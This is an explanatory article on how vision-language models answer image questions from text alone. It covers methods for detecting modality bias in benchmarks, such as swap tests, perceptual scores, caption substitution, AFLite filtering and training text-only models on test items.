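# Language priors in vision-language benchmarks: detecting modality bias and removing biased items

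## How a model can answer a question about an image without seeing it

Visual question answering is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. A vision-language benchmark is a fixed set of items, each consisting of an image, a question about it, the correct answer and often a list of answer options. Researchers report the share of items an AI model answers correctly, usually as evidence of how well the model understands images.

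A correct answer to a question about an image doesn't necessarily show that the model used the image, because the model can often infer the answer from the text. A language prior is what a model expects the answer to be, based on the text and its training, before it receives any image. Researchers can measure the effect of these priors with a text-only test, which runs the benchmark without its images. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran this test with five recent models on 18 widely used benchmarks. The models still got 66.7% of the items right in AI2D, a benchmark of school science diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions from many disciplines.

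A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In the usual design, developers take an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text, then train a connection between them on pairs of images and text (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*). The language model produces the answer, and can do so without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro 200 questions about images but attached no images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

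Benchmark questions are either multiple-choice or open-answer. Guessing at random on multiple-choice questions earns a predictable score, called the chance level, which is 25% with four options. On open-answer questions the model has to produce the answer itself, and a blind guess rarely succeeds unless there are few likely answers. The format changes scores a great deal even when the image is present. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the DatologyAI Team (2026) removed the options from AI2D questions, and the average accuracy of 27 models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Some of that drop comes from losing lucky guesses, and some from the fact that naming an answer is harder than recognising one.

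### The first VQA dataset

The problem was already present in the task's first large dataset, *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which contained three questions for each of 204,721 photographs. The people writing the questions were told to ask only ones that required the image. An open answer earned full credit if at least three of ten people had given the same one. Answering "yes" to every question scored 29.66%. A neural network that read only the question scored 50.39%, and a version that also received the image scored 57.75%. On yes/no questions, the image added about two points. People scored 83.30% with the image but only 40.81% without it, which was lower than the question-only network's score. The network had trained on the dataset's own questions and could learn which answers tended to follow which wording. This is a likelier explanation for its higher score than a small network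 of 2015 having more common sense than people.

Later work showed that those regularities were crude. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, found that "yes" was correct for 68% of the yes/no questions and "tennis" for 41% of the questions starting "What sport is". The most extreme case reported by Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, was questions beginning "Do you see a", where answering "yes" without reading further was right 87% of the time. They credited Zhang and colleagues with the explanation that question writers could see the image and tended to ask about things in it, such as a clock tower. Balancing "yes" and "no" answers over the whole dataset would not have helped, since "Is there a clock" could still predict "yes" while "Is the man standing" predicted "no". Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced each question separately in a second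 version of the dataset, VQA v2, by pairing it with two similar images that have different answers.

### Where the answer comes from

The most obvious way a model can answer without the image is by using world knowledge. One AI2D item asks, "How many stages are in the development of a mosquito?" A model trained on basic biology text can answer "four" without the diagram. The DatologyAI Team found this item by giving models only the question text. Such items are often easy to fix. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing "What is the capital of Nebraska?" with a question about the capital of the area highlighted in the image.

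A model can also guess from how things typically look, but this is less reliable than using factual knowledge. Given the VQA v2 question "What color is the toilet?" without the image, a model replied that most toilets are white and correctly answered white. The guess would have been wrong if the photograph had shown a pink toilet, whereas the answer to a question about how mosquitoes develop is the same whatever the photograph shows. Such guesses are likely to be right because photographs mostly show ordinary things.

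Some questions can be answered from their text alone. An item in MathVision, a collection of competition mathematics problems, asks how many times someone writes the digit 2 when writing out the numbers from 1 to 30. The digit appears three times in the units place (2, 12, 22) and ten times in the tens place (20 to 29), which makes 13, so the picture isn't needed. Chen and colleagues found a shorter example in another benchmark, where the question includes its own answer: "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?"

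A model can also exploit a skewed distribution of answers across a benchmark, even when the question itself contains no clue. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answer is "2" for over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a set of questions about space and objects in videos, so a model that always says "2" will get more than half of them right. A model could learn this pattern from similar questions, but not from general knowledge. Brown and colleagues therefore distinguish knowledge-based shortcuts, which a model brings from its earlier training, from statistical shortcuts, which it can learn from regularities in the benchmark. They measure the statistical shortcuts by training a text-only model on the benchmark's own questions.

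Hints in the answer options are often statistical too. CV-Bench includes questions about which of two objects is closer. Brown and colleagues counted 64 such questions in which one of the objects was books, and the books were closer in 60. A bookcase appeared in 42 questions and was never the closer object, perhaps because bookcases stand against the far wall. A model that has learned this pattern can answer from the objects' names alone. In other items, the wrong options are implausible. Agrawal and colleagues tried to prevent this in the multiple-choice version of their 2015 dataset by asking three people to answer each question without seeing the image and using their answers as wrong options.

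Memorised test items differ from all of these. Such an item may require the image, and a well-informed person could not answer it from the text, but the model succeeds because the question and its answer were in its training data. Unlike the mosquito question, which will be easy for every competent language model, a memorised item is easy only for models trained on it. The fault therefore lies in the training data, and the item itself may be sound.

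It is hard to tell the two apart from outside. Chen and colleagues looked for vision-language models that, without images, outscored their underlying language models. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points above its language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They took gaps like this as a sign that test items had leaked into the image-and-text training. But Mixtral's score rose from 25.7% to 35.1% when they first showed it two worked examples, which reduce refusals and teach the answer format. Roughly half of the gap may therefore come from format. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt significantly raised models' accuracy. This too could reflect either leaked items or familiarity with the dataset's patterns.

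### Four kinds of item

An item has a modality bias when either the text or the image is enough to determine the answer without the other. Items therefore fall into four kinds, depending on whether the text alone is enough and whether the image alone is enough.

| | Text alone is enough | Text alone is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Image alone is enough** | Redundant | Image-dominant |
| **Image alone is not enough** | Text-dominant | Synergistic |

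In multiple-choice items, "image alone" means the image and the answer options without the real question. Without the options, a model has no information about what is being asked. In the 2015 open-answer results, a network that received only the image scored 28.13%, slightly worse than always answering "yes".

In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) give examples of text-dominant and image-dominant items. A question about the layers of the Earth is text-dominant because a model still answered it after they replaced the picture with an unrelated diagram of a brain. An item about symbiosis is image-dominant. When they replaced its question with an unrelated one, the model still picked the symbiotic relationship because that option matched the picture.

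Madaan and colleagues define synergy as information that the modalities provide jointly and that neither provides alone. Their example is sarcasm in a video, which a viewer detects when the words conflict with the speaker's tone of voice or facial expression. They cite POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models report objects that are not in the image, as a source of synergistic items. POPE asks both "yes" and "no" questions about the same images, and neither the image nor the question alone determines the answer. When Madaan and colleagues shuffled either one, accuracy fell to about chance.

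One example of a redundant item is a photograph of a ripe banana with the question "What color is the banana?" and the options yellow, blue, red and purple. A model could choose yellow from the question and options without the photograph, or from the photograph and options without the question. Redundant items make evaluation difficult because a correct answer does not show whether the model relied on the question or the image.

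The labels depend on which model is answering. A model that has never learned how mosquitoes develop needs the diagram to answer the AI2D item, so the item is not text-dominant for that model.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Studies of language priors tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that an item can be answered without the image, that a model answered it without using the image, and that a benchmark's total score is inflated.

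If models reliably answer an item correctly from its text alone, there is some way to answer it without the image. Failure on this text-only test is weaker evidence that the item needs the image. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that even when models do poorly on part of the input, a dataset can still contain trivial patterns that are visible only in the full input.

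A text-only test cannot show whether a model ignores an image when it receives one. Text-only research on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), demonstrates the problem. Models can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 600 examples that simple shortcuts could solve and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. A model relying on the shortcut would have kept its old answer and been wrong. The model they tested, which had trained on the full input, mostly used the context. It was right 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and 42% of the time for the eighth.

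That result does not automatically carry over to images. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran a related test on ten datasets, including VQA v2. They swapped in part of another example and checked whether the prediction changed. How much models relied on part of the input varied by dataset. Their argument about method still applies generally. Success on partial input shows that the data contain a clue, but it does not establish whether a model given the full input uses that clue.

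It is even harder to tell whether a model used the image for a single answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone does not show this, so researchers have to infer it by comparing answers with and without the image. Even that comparison is ambiguous for a redundant item, because the model will say "yellow" whether it uses the image or guesses. Asadi and colleagues, who report some of the most striking results in this literature, explicitly do not claim that models never use images.

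A model's text-only score is a poor estimate of how much answering from text inflates its total score. Suppose that half the items in a benchmark can be answered from the text alone, and that a model can answer 80% of the items in each half from the image and never guesses. It will get every item right in the text-answerable half and 80% in the other, for a total of 90%. Its text-only score is 50%, but it would have scored 80% using only the image, so the shortcut adds just 10 points. The shortcut raises the total only on items that the model could not have answered from the image.

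Published figures can overstate how often models answer correctly without using the image. Asadi and colleagues found that four frontier models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. This ratio does not subtract the accuracy expected from chance. Their test of VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark among the six, used yes/no questions, so a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random. Yuan and colleagues report that average scores fell by 20.3 points after they cleaned their pool of 18 benchmarks. But besides text-answerable items, they removed faulty items and items that models got right more than 90% of the time. Removing easy items lowers the average even if models used the images to answer them.

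Inflation is not universal, either. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 images with their original questions from 21 public benchmarks, including AI2D, and required open answers. Six smaller open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, got 40% to 69% right with the image and 5% to 9% without it, so most of the score on those questions, in that format, depended on the image.

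## Testing a whole benchmark with one input removed or replaced

To find out how much a benchmark's score depends on the image, researchers run the same model on the same items several times and change what it receives. Madaan and colleagues use four runs:

1. In the normal run, the model receives each item's own image and text.
2. In the text-only run, it receives the item's own text with an image from another, randomly chosen item.
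3. In the image-only run, it receives the item's own image and answer options with a question from another item.
4. In the last run, both the image and the question come from other items.

The last run measures the chance level. On AI2D, the set of school science diagrams, the score was 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. The normal score was 77%, the text-only score 61% and the image-only score 30%. The text without the right diagram therefore raised the score 35 points above chance, while the diagram without the right question raised it only 4.

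### Turning the scores into a measure

The simplest measure is the vision-blind gap:

vision-blind gap = accuracy with images − accuracy without images

On *HumanVQA* (2026), a set of 960 items, GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the images and 54.3% without them, a gap of 34.1 points.

A small gap can mean that the text is enough or that the model processes images too poorly for them to help, so the gap is hard to interpret without the two scores behind it. Singla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hard new questions about their images without showing it the original questions. Phi-4 Multimodal got 10% of these right with the image and 3% without it, so it could hardly answer them in either case. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, Madaan and colleagues measured 39% in the normal run and 37% with the wrong images, so the score barely depended on having the right image.

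The gap can also be negative. *PragMatch* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish text-image pairs that clash for effect from pairs that simply don't match. Three of the four models did better without the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.3% from text alone and 13.4% with the image, where chance was 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the image pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

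Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, proposed a measure based on swapping. For each item, they record whether the model is right with the original image (1 or 0). They then keep the question, substitute images drawn at random from the test set, and subtract the share of those attempts that the model gets right. They used five substitutes per item. Averaging over all items and dividing by a scaling factor Z gives the score:

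Perceptual Score for images = (accuracy with own images − accuracy with swapped images) / Z

Swapping the questions instead gives the score for questions.

Z can be 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer in the training data, which is the room for improvement over that trivial strategy. Z can also be the model's normal accuracy, which makes the score the share of its accuracy that the model loses.

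The choice of version can change which model appears to rely more on images. On VQA v2, a model called LXMERT scored 68.97% normally and 36.46% with swapped images, a loss of 32.51 points. Always giving the most common answer scored 31.42%, which is 68.58 points below a perfect score. Dividing the loss by those 68.58 points gives 47.4%, the first version of the score. The second version is 47.2%. LMH, a model trained to rely less on patterns in the questions, fell from 54.33% to 27.90%, which gives 38.5% by the first version and 48.6% by the second. LXMERT therefore appears to rely more on images by the first version, and LMH slightly more by the second. Gat and colleagues recommend considering both.

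The ratio that Asadi and colleagues reported divides by the model's own accuracy, which doesn't account for guessing. On yes/no questions, LXMERT fell from 85.30% to 64.58%, a loss of 24% of its accuracy, but even a fall to 49.49%, the accuracy of always giving the same answer, would have been a loss of only 42%.

Gat and colleagues used the Perceptual Score to help explain why CSS did so well on VQA-CP, a version of VQA in which the common answers differ between the training and test questions. CSS, the most accurate model they tested there, scored 83.11% on yes/no questions and still scored 82.52% when they swapped the images. CSS generates extra training examples, which they found had evened out the proportions of "yes" and "no" in training. When they trained LMH on the same balance of answers, without changing any image or question, its overall accuracy rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, almost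 matching CSS. CSS's improvement therefore came mostly from a change in the answer distribution.

### Ways to withhold the image

Researchers withhold images in different ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

| What replaces the image | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No visual information gets through | Some models require an image, and others may refuse to answer |
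| A blank or random-noise image | Works with models that require an image | The unusual input may change how the model behaves |
| Another item's image | The input looks ordinary | The new image may suggest an answer of its own |
| A caption | Tests whether a description can replace the picture | The caption carries visual information |

Some studies have to mix methods. HumanVQA sent only text to the models that accept text-only input and used a uniform grey image for eight that don't, so the two groups' results are not strictly comparable.

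Madaan and colleagues chose swapping because training rarely includes blank images or empty questions, so models may respond to them unpredictably. A swapped image is still an ordinary photograph or diagram, but it is unrelated to the question.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found good evidence for this worry. They added an "unknown" option to the questions and counted how often models chose it. With no image, Gemma-12B and Qwen3-32B never chose it. When the researchers mixed the images with 75% random noise, the two models chose it 78% and 81% of the time, even though the images still contained part of the picture. When the researchers instead blacked out three quarters of the image, the figures were 9% and 5%. A fall in accuracy under noise may therefore partly reflect the model's tendency to decline to answer.

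Swapping has a different weakness, because the new image can itself support an answer, so the test doesn't simply remove information. If the question is "Is there a dog?" and the correct answer is "yes", a substitute photograph with a dog still supports the right answer, while one without a dog supports the wrong one. *SHAPE* (2022) divides swaps into those where the new image comes from an item with the same correct answer and those where the answers differ. The two kinds shift the score in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel out.

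Refusals complicate every method. A model that declines to answer scores zero on an item it might have guessed correctly, and small changes to the prompt can alter how often this happens. As the previous section described, two worked examples added about nine points to Mixtral's score on MMMU without images. Scores without images can differ even more between models. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on PoVisLE, a benchmark about Polish language and culture. On multiple-choice items, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 61% with the image and 4% without it, while Qwen3.5-397B, with its reasoning mode on, scored 66% and 29%. Claude may have had weaker expectations about the answers or declined more often, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Reasoning mode also raised Gemma-4-31B's score without images from 12% to 24%.

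A prompt that requires an answer measures how well the model can guess, while one that allows refusal measures what the model will answer when it can decline. Both measurements are reasonable, but their scores are not comparable. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would show the difference.

### Results for 23 benchmarks

*Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, by Madaan and colleagues, is the broadest application of the four runs, covering 23 benchmarks. Its main results come from three Cambrian-1 models, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. For each item, they took the majority vote of the three to reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. The three are built on different language models but belong to the same family, so the vote can't remove quirks they all share.

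The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote in percent for eight of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Normal | Text-only | Image-only | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| GQA (everyday photographs) | 65 | 32 | 7 | 6 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 39 | 37 | 24 | 19 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |
| MMBench, English (20 abilities) | 84 | 37 | 72 | 31 |
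| MMStar (six abilities) | 50 | 23 | 34 | 24 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| COCO (counting and position) | 80 | 26 | 28 | 26 |

Madaan and colleagues report that text alone helped on every benchmark of general or expert knowledge. The gain over the mismatched run was 34.94 points on AI2D, 26 on GQA, 17.5 on ScienceQA and 11.35 on MMMU. It was 11.69 points on ChartQA and 12.19 on TextVQA, although these ask about charts and about writing in photographs, where one would expect the question text to help little. Text alone also helped on BLINK, RealWorldQA and Omni3D, three benchmarks that emphasise visual skills.

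Images could be just as informative without the original question. On MMBench, models given an unrelated question scored 41 points higher than in the mismatched run. They still had the original answer options, which could reveal the answer, as in the symbiosis item. Models also showed image-only gains on SEED-Bench, MMVP, Q-Bench and MMMU-Pro.

Kołos and colleagues found the same weakness with much newer models, in a benchmark they had screened for it. While building PoVisLE, they gave models the images and answer options without the questions, and reviewed any item that the models solved too often. Six model configurations still got 40% to 56% of the multiple-choice items in the finished benchmark right without the question. For Qwen3.5-397B in its ordinary mode, removing the question lowered accuracy only from 45% to 40%. The models got none of the open-answer items right without the question.

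Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text bias have often introduced image bias. MMStar fits this pattern. Chen and colleagues built it by discarding items that models could answer without images, and its text-only score was no better than its score in the mismatched run, while its image-only score was 10 points higher. But the comparison does not show that the filtering created the image bias. A filter that removes only text-answerable items leaves image-answerable ones in place, and they make up a larger share of what remains. Establishing the cause would require testing the same benchmark before and after the filtering.

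Of the 23 benchmarks, only POPE, MME, V* and COCO appeared to need both inputs. Like POPE, MME pairs "yes" and "no" questions. Which benchmarks count as needing both inputs is a matter of judgment, since POPE's text-only score was still 6 points above its mismatched score.

POPE requires the model to see the image, but a rough impression is often enough. Lan and colleagues ran the benchmark while deleting most of the image tokens, the pieces of encoded image that the language model receives. With 75% of the tokens deleted, two models lost only about 3 points. The image encoder may have already spread information across the tokens, so that the remaining quarter still described most of the picture. But scores followed a similar pattern when Lan and colleagues applied black masking to the image before encoding.

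### Averages that hide opposite effects

The overall score on COCO was 26% in both the text-only run and the mismatched run. On questions about where one object is relative to another, the text-only score was 54%, against 32% in the mismatched run. On counting questions it was 4%, against 22%. These differences cancelled out in the average, so the overall scores showed no sign of text bias. ADE, another set of questions about counting and position, had the same pattern.

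Swapping the photographs probably caused the very low counting score. If the question is how many giraffes there are and the substitute photograph has none, the model has good reason to choose zero, which would be wrong whenever the original photograph contained any. With no photograph, it might have guessed "two" and sometimes been right. The swapped run would then understate how well the model can guess from text. A second run with no image could check this.

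Results also varied within other benchmarks. In ScienceQA, text-only performance accounted for most of the accuracy on questions for grades 10 to 12. In MMMU and its successor MMMU-Pro, results varied by academic subject. Madaan and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the four runs within each question type or subject.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models depended on text at least as much as smaller ones. On MMMU, accuracy rose from 42% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 49% for the 34-billion-parameter model, while text-only accuracy rose from 35% to 42%. On AI2D, the normal score rose by 7 points and the text-only score by 8. Since the larger model improved as much with the wrong images as with the right ones, its higher scores on these benchmarks are not evidence of better vision. However, the three models differ in their underlying language models as well as in size, and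 the 13-billion-parameter one did worse on MMMU than the smallest.

Madaan and colleagues also compared the 8-billion-parameter Cambrian model with three others, the newest being Qwen3-VL from late 2025. Most of the biases persisted. On the Chinese version of MMBench, Qwen3-VL scored 88% normally and 75% with an unrelated question, compared with 76% and 68% for Cambrian. On Omni3D, which asks about the depth and distance of objects, the bias shifted from text to images. Cambrian gained 6 points from text alone and none from images alone, while Qwen3-VL gained none from text alone and 18 points from images alone. A benchmark's bias profile can therefore go out of date as models change.

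Using the mismatched run as the chance level can also be misleading, as results from the newer models show. On MMMU, Cambrian and Qwen3-VL both scored 35% in the text-only run. But Cambrian scored 25% in the mismatched run and Qwen3-VL only 8%, so the apparent text-only gain was 10 points for Cambrian and 27 for Qwen3-VL. Random guessing would score far above 8%, since most of the questions have four options. Qwen3-VL probably often declined to pick an option when the inputs didn't match. Also comparing each score with the calculated chance level guards against overstating the gain.

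### Replacing the image with a caption

Unlike a text-only test, a caption test checks whether a model needs the picture itself or only a description of it. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, tested eight open-weight models on nine benchmarks, giving them the original image, a caption written by InternVL3-14B, no image, a white image, or random noise.

Two of their measures are shares of the model's normal accuracy:

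Visual Dependence = (accuracy with image − accuracy with no image) / accuracy with image

Caption Substitution = (accuracy with image − accuracy with caption) / accuracy with image

The second name is confusing because a low value means the caption is a good substitute for the picture. Zero means the caption works as well as the picture, and a negative value means the caption works better.

The third measure compares how much the image and the caption each help. Fu and colleagues first average the accuracy with no image, a white image and noise to get a baseline. The image gain is the accuracy with the image minus this baseline, and the caption gain is the same for the caption. Then, for each item:

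Modality Differential = (image gain − caption gain) / (size of image gain + size of caption gain)

The result ranges from −1, where only the caption helps, to +1, where only the image helps. The baseline relies on the three ways of withholding the image being roughly equivalent, but the "unknown" choices that Lan and colleagues counted suggest that they are not equivalent for some models.

In about a third of the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, models did at least as well with a caption as with the image. They may still need visual information in these cases, because a caption can supply it. On CountBench, where models count the objects in a photograph, average accuracy fell from 78.6% with the image to 9.5% without it, a Visual Dependence of 87.9%, but captions recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

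On MMMU, by contrast, average accuracy was 46.5% with the images and 42.7% without them, so Visual Dependence was only 8.3%. Fu and colleagues interpret low values as a likely sign that answers had leaked, but models answering from general knowledge, as in the mosquito question, would produce the same result. Visual Dependence was even lower on RealWorldQA, at −10.7%, but this ratio means very little because accuracy was only 5.5% with the images and 6.1% without them.

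A caption can also help for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. InternVL3.5-30B scored 45.3% on MMMU with the images, and its Caption Substitution of −26.2% implies a score of about 57% with captions. Part of this improvement may have occurred because the captions came from a stronger model, InternVL3-14B, which itself scored 57.4% on MMMU. Captions can also be wrong. In one example from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, the caption described a half-hidden yellow object as cylindrical or rounded. A model that had correctly identified the object as a cube from the image answered "cylinder" from the caption.

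### Separating luck from answerability

A right answer without the image may be a lucky guess, even when the question is open-ended. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test to measure how much luck was involved. Their benchmark has 522 tasks about what people infer at a glance from images and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. Models write their own answers, and another model grades them against a list of required points. GPT-6-astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them.

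In three runs without images or videos, GPT-6-astra passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time. Many open questions have just two plausible answers, so a coin flip is a useful comparison. Fair coin flips would pass one task in eight all three times and seven in eight at least once. At that rate, about ten of the 67 tasks would have passed every time by luck alone. The lower count of four gives no reason to think the model could reliably answer some group of tasks from the text.

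The individual answers support this reading. Asked whether someone in a rowing boat had passed in front of or behind another boat, the model correctly answered "behind" but changed its answer on the next two tries. On a question about which side of a player a puck had passed, it guessed correctly without the video but was wrong on all three tries with it. The model did infer a flash flood from the wording of one question, which was about the physical process that had created a "muddy channel" rescue workers were clearing. The model had been instructed not to guess when it lacked information, so requiring a guess would probably have produced more passes by luck.

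Luck matters even more when researchers count an item as answerable if any model gets it right. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models correctly answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46.1%) without the image. If five models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 76% of the time. The expected figure for the real set is different, because it also contained open-answer questions and some models may have refused to answer. Still, one correct answer among five models is weak evidence that a question can be answered without the image. The share also depended on the choice of models, and fell to 38.3% when one was left out.

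For multiple-choice questions, researchers can repeat the test with the options in a different order. Kołos and colleagues rotate the options so that each appears once in every position, and count an item as correct only if the model is right every time. With four options, a random guesser succeeds with probability (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%. Across PoVisLE's multiple-choice items, which have between two and eight options, the chance level was 0.38%. The text-only scores of Claude (4%) and Qwen (29%) are both well above that.

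Requiring success on every try also misses real clues. If the text raises the probability of a correct answer to 70%, the model will pass three tries in a row only 34% of the time. The number of successes out of many tries is more informative than a pass or fail. If the model's settings make it always give the same output to the same input, repetition is useless unless the researcher changes something, such as the order of the options.

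A model can also answer consistently without using a clue in the item. If it says "no" to every yes/no question, it will pass all three tries on every question whose answer is "no". Pairing questions with opposite answers, as POPE does, reveals this bias, because a model that always gives the same answer gets only one of each pair right.

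## Training a text-only model on the benchmark's own questions

A text-only test misses patterns that exist only in the benchmark if the model has not trained on the benchmark's own questions. For example, books are nearly always the closer object in CV-Bench.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, measured how much a test without video can miss when the model hasn't been fine-tuned on similar questions. They used multiple-choice questions about short clips of people handling objects, such as whether someone covered or uncovered something. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each question three times without the video, shuffling the options each time, and discarded every question it got right all three times. On the remaining evaluation questions, the model scored 19.3% without the video. After they fine-tuned it, with the videos, on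 training questions that had passed the same filter, it scored 49.8% without the video. Six other models also gained at least 20 points.

Part of that rise comes from the filter. Discarding the questions that a model gets right pushes its score on the remaining ones below chance, so a model with different guessing habits would do better without having learned anything useful. But this can only explain a rise to about chance, and the fine-tuned model scored far above that. Shin and colleagues suspect that the wording of the options was related to the correct answer, but they did not identify the pattern.

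In *PragMatch*, a classifier trained only on the captions labelled 99.6% of the items correctly. The captions that clash with their images for effect were real social-media posts, and a language model wrote the others, so the classifier could largely succeed by telling the two writing styles apart.

### From hypothesis-only tests to AFLite

Training a model on only part of the input became common in natural language inference. To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

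The workers' writing habits revealed the labels. Across the dataset, negations tended to signal a false hypothesis, and statements of purpose an uncertain one. For example, one premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks. For the false hypothesis, a worker wrote that the woman was not taking money for any of her sticks, and for the uncertain one, that she was selling them to provide for her family.

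In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their classifier beat always guessing the most common label on six, and on the other four it learned only to guess that label. They argued that answering from background knowledge about the world might be a legitimate part of understanding language, while answering from statistical irregularities in a dataset was harder to defend. Brown and colleagues later drew much the same distinction between knowledge-based and statistical shortcuts.

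Gururangan and colleagues warned that trying to remove bias by deleting the items that the classifier gets right can create new clues. If "no" appears mostly in false hypotheses, deleting the false hypotheses that contain it leaves the word mostly in the other two classes. A model can then learn that "no" means the hypothesis is not false.

AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering, reduces this problem by scoring the items again after each round of deletions. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it while building a set of common-sense questions, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on other datasets. It works as follows:

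1. Train a language model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining items at random. Train a simple linear classifier on one part and use it to predict the answers in the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
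4. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

On SNLI, this filtering reduced the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model, from 92.6% to 62.6%. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random subset of the same size, so having less training data explains only about 4 of the 30 points. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of items in a single round, using one model, accuracy fell only to 72.1%, so the repeated scoring with many classifiers made a substantial difference.

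Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that AFLite had deleted some items that were easy for legitimate reasons. Its classifiers used both the premise and the hypothesis, so a high score meant that an item was predictable, but not that it could be answered from either one alone. A classifier meant to find text-dominant items in a vision-language benchmark must receive only the text.

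### The Test-set Stress-Test

The method of Brown and colleagues, which they call the Test-set Stress-Test, trains a text-only model on the benchmark that it is meant to examine:

1. Divide the benchmark's items into five parts, called folds.
2. Take Qwen2-7B, a language model that cannot process images, and fine-tune it on the text and correct answers of the items in four folds. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.
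3. Test the tuned model on the fifth fold.
4. Start again from the original model with a different fold held out, until every fold has had its turn.

Each item thus receives a prediction from a model that did not train on it, so memorising answers doesn't help. The model improves only if something it learned from the other items carries over. The five runs together take about 20 minutes on four A100 graphics processors.

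The benchmark's score is the accuracy over all the held-out predictions. Each item x also gets its own score, s(x), which is the tuned model's confidence in the correct answer when x was in the held-out fold. Both scores mix what the model learned from the benchmark with what it already knew. To separate the two, the researchers subtract the results of the untrained model:

benchmark gain = accuracy after tuning − accuracy before tuning

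Δs(x) = s(x) − the untrained model's confidence in the correct answer to x

Suppose the untrained model gives the correct answer to the mosquito question a probability of 0.90, and the tuned model gives it 0.92. The item has a high s(x), but Δs(x) is only 0.02 because the model could already answer the question before tuning. If the probability for a question about the books rises from 0.50 to 0.94, Δs(x) is 0.44, and nearly half of the tuned model's confidence came from training on the benchmark's other items.

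Brown and colleagues train on the test set itself because some patterns arise from the way its designers sampled or filtered the questions, and a separate training set might not share them. A vision-language model under evaluation should never have trained on the test set, but it can still learn such patterns if its developers train it on similar data. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's procedure, using other videos from the same sources, and fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it. The gains are almost equal, but they may come from different questions, so the model may still have learned something about vision.

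*ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilt VSI-Bench with new labels and questions, offers more direct evidence that models trained on such data rely on what they learned about the answers. Counting answers in VSI-Bench are always at least 2, because it leaves out counting questions about objects that appear only once. When asked to count objects in a black video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered zero 99.8% of the time. VST-7B-SFT, a version of that model fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, did so only 0.4% of the time.

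### Knowledge and learnable patterns

The table shows how much the text-only model gained from training on each benchmark, according to the revised paper by Brown and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Gain in text-only accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and objects in videos) | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position, depth and distance) | +13.1 |
| MMStar (six abilities) | +5.4 |
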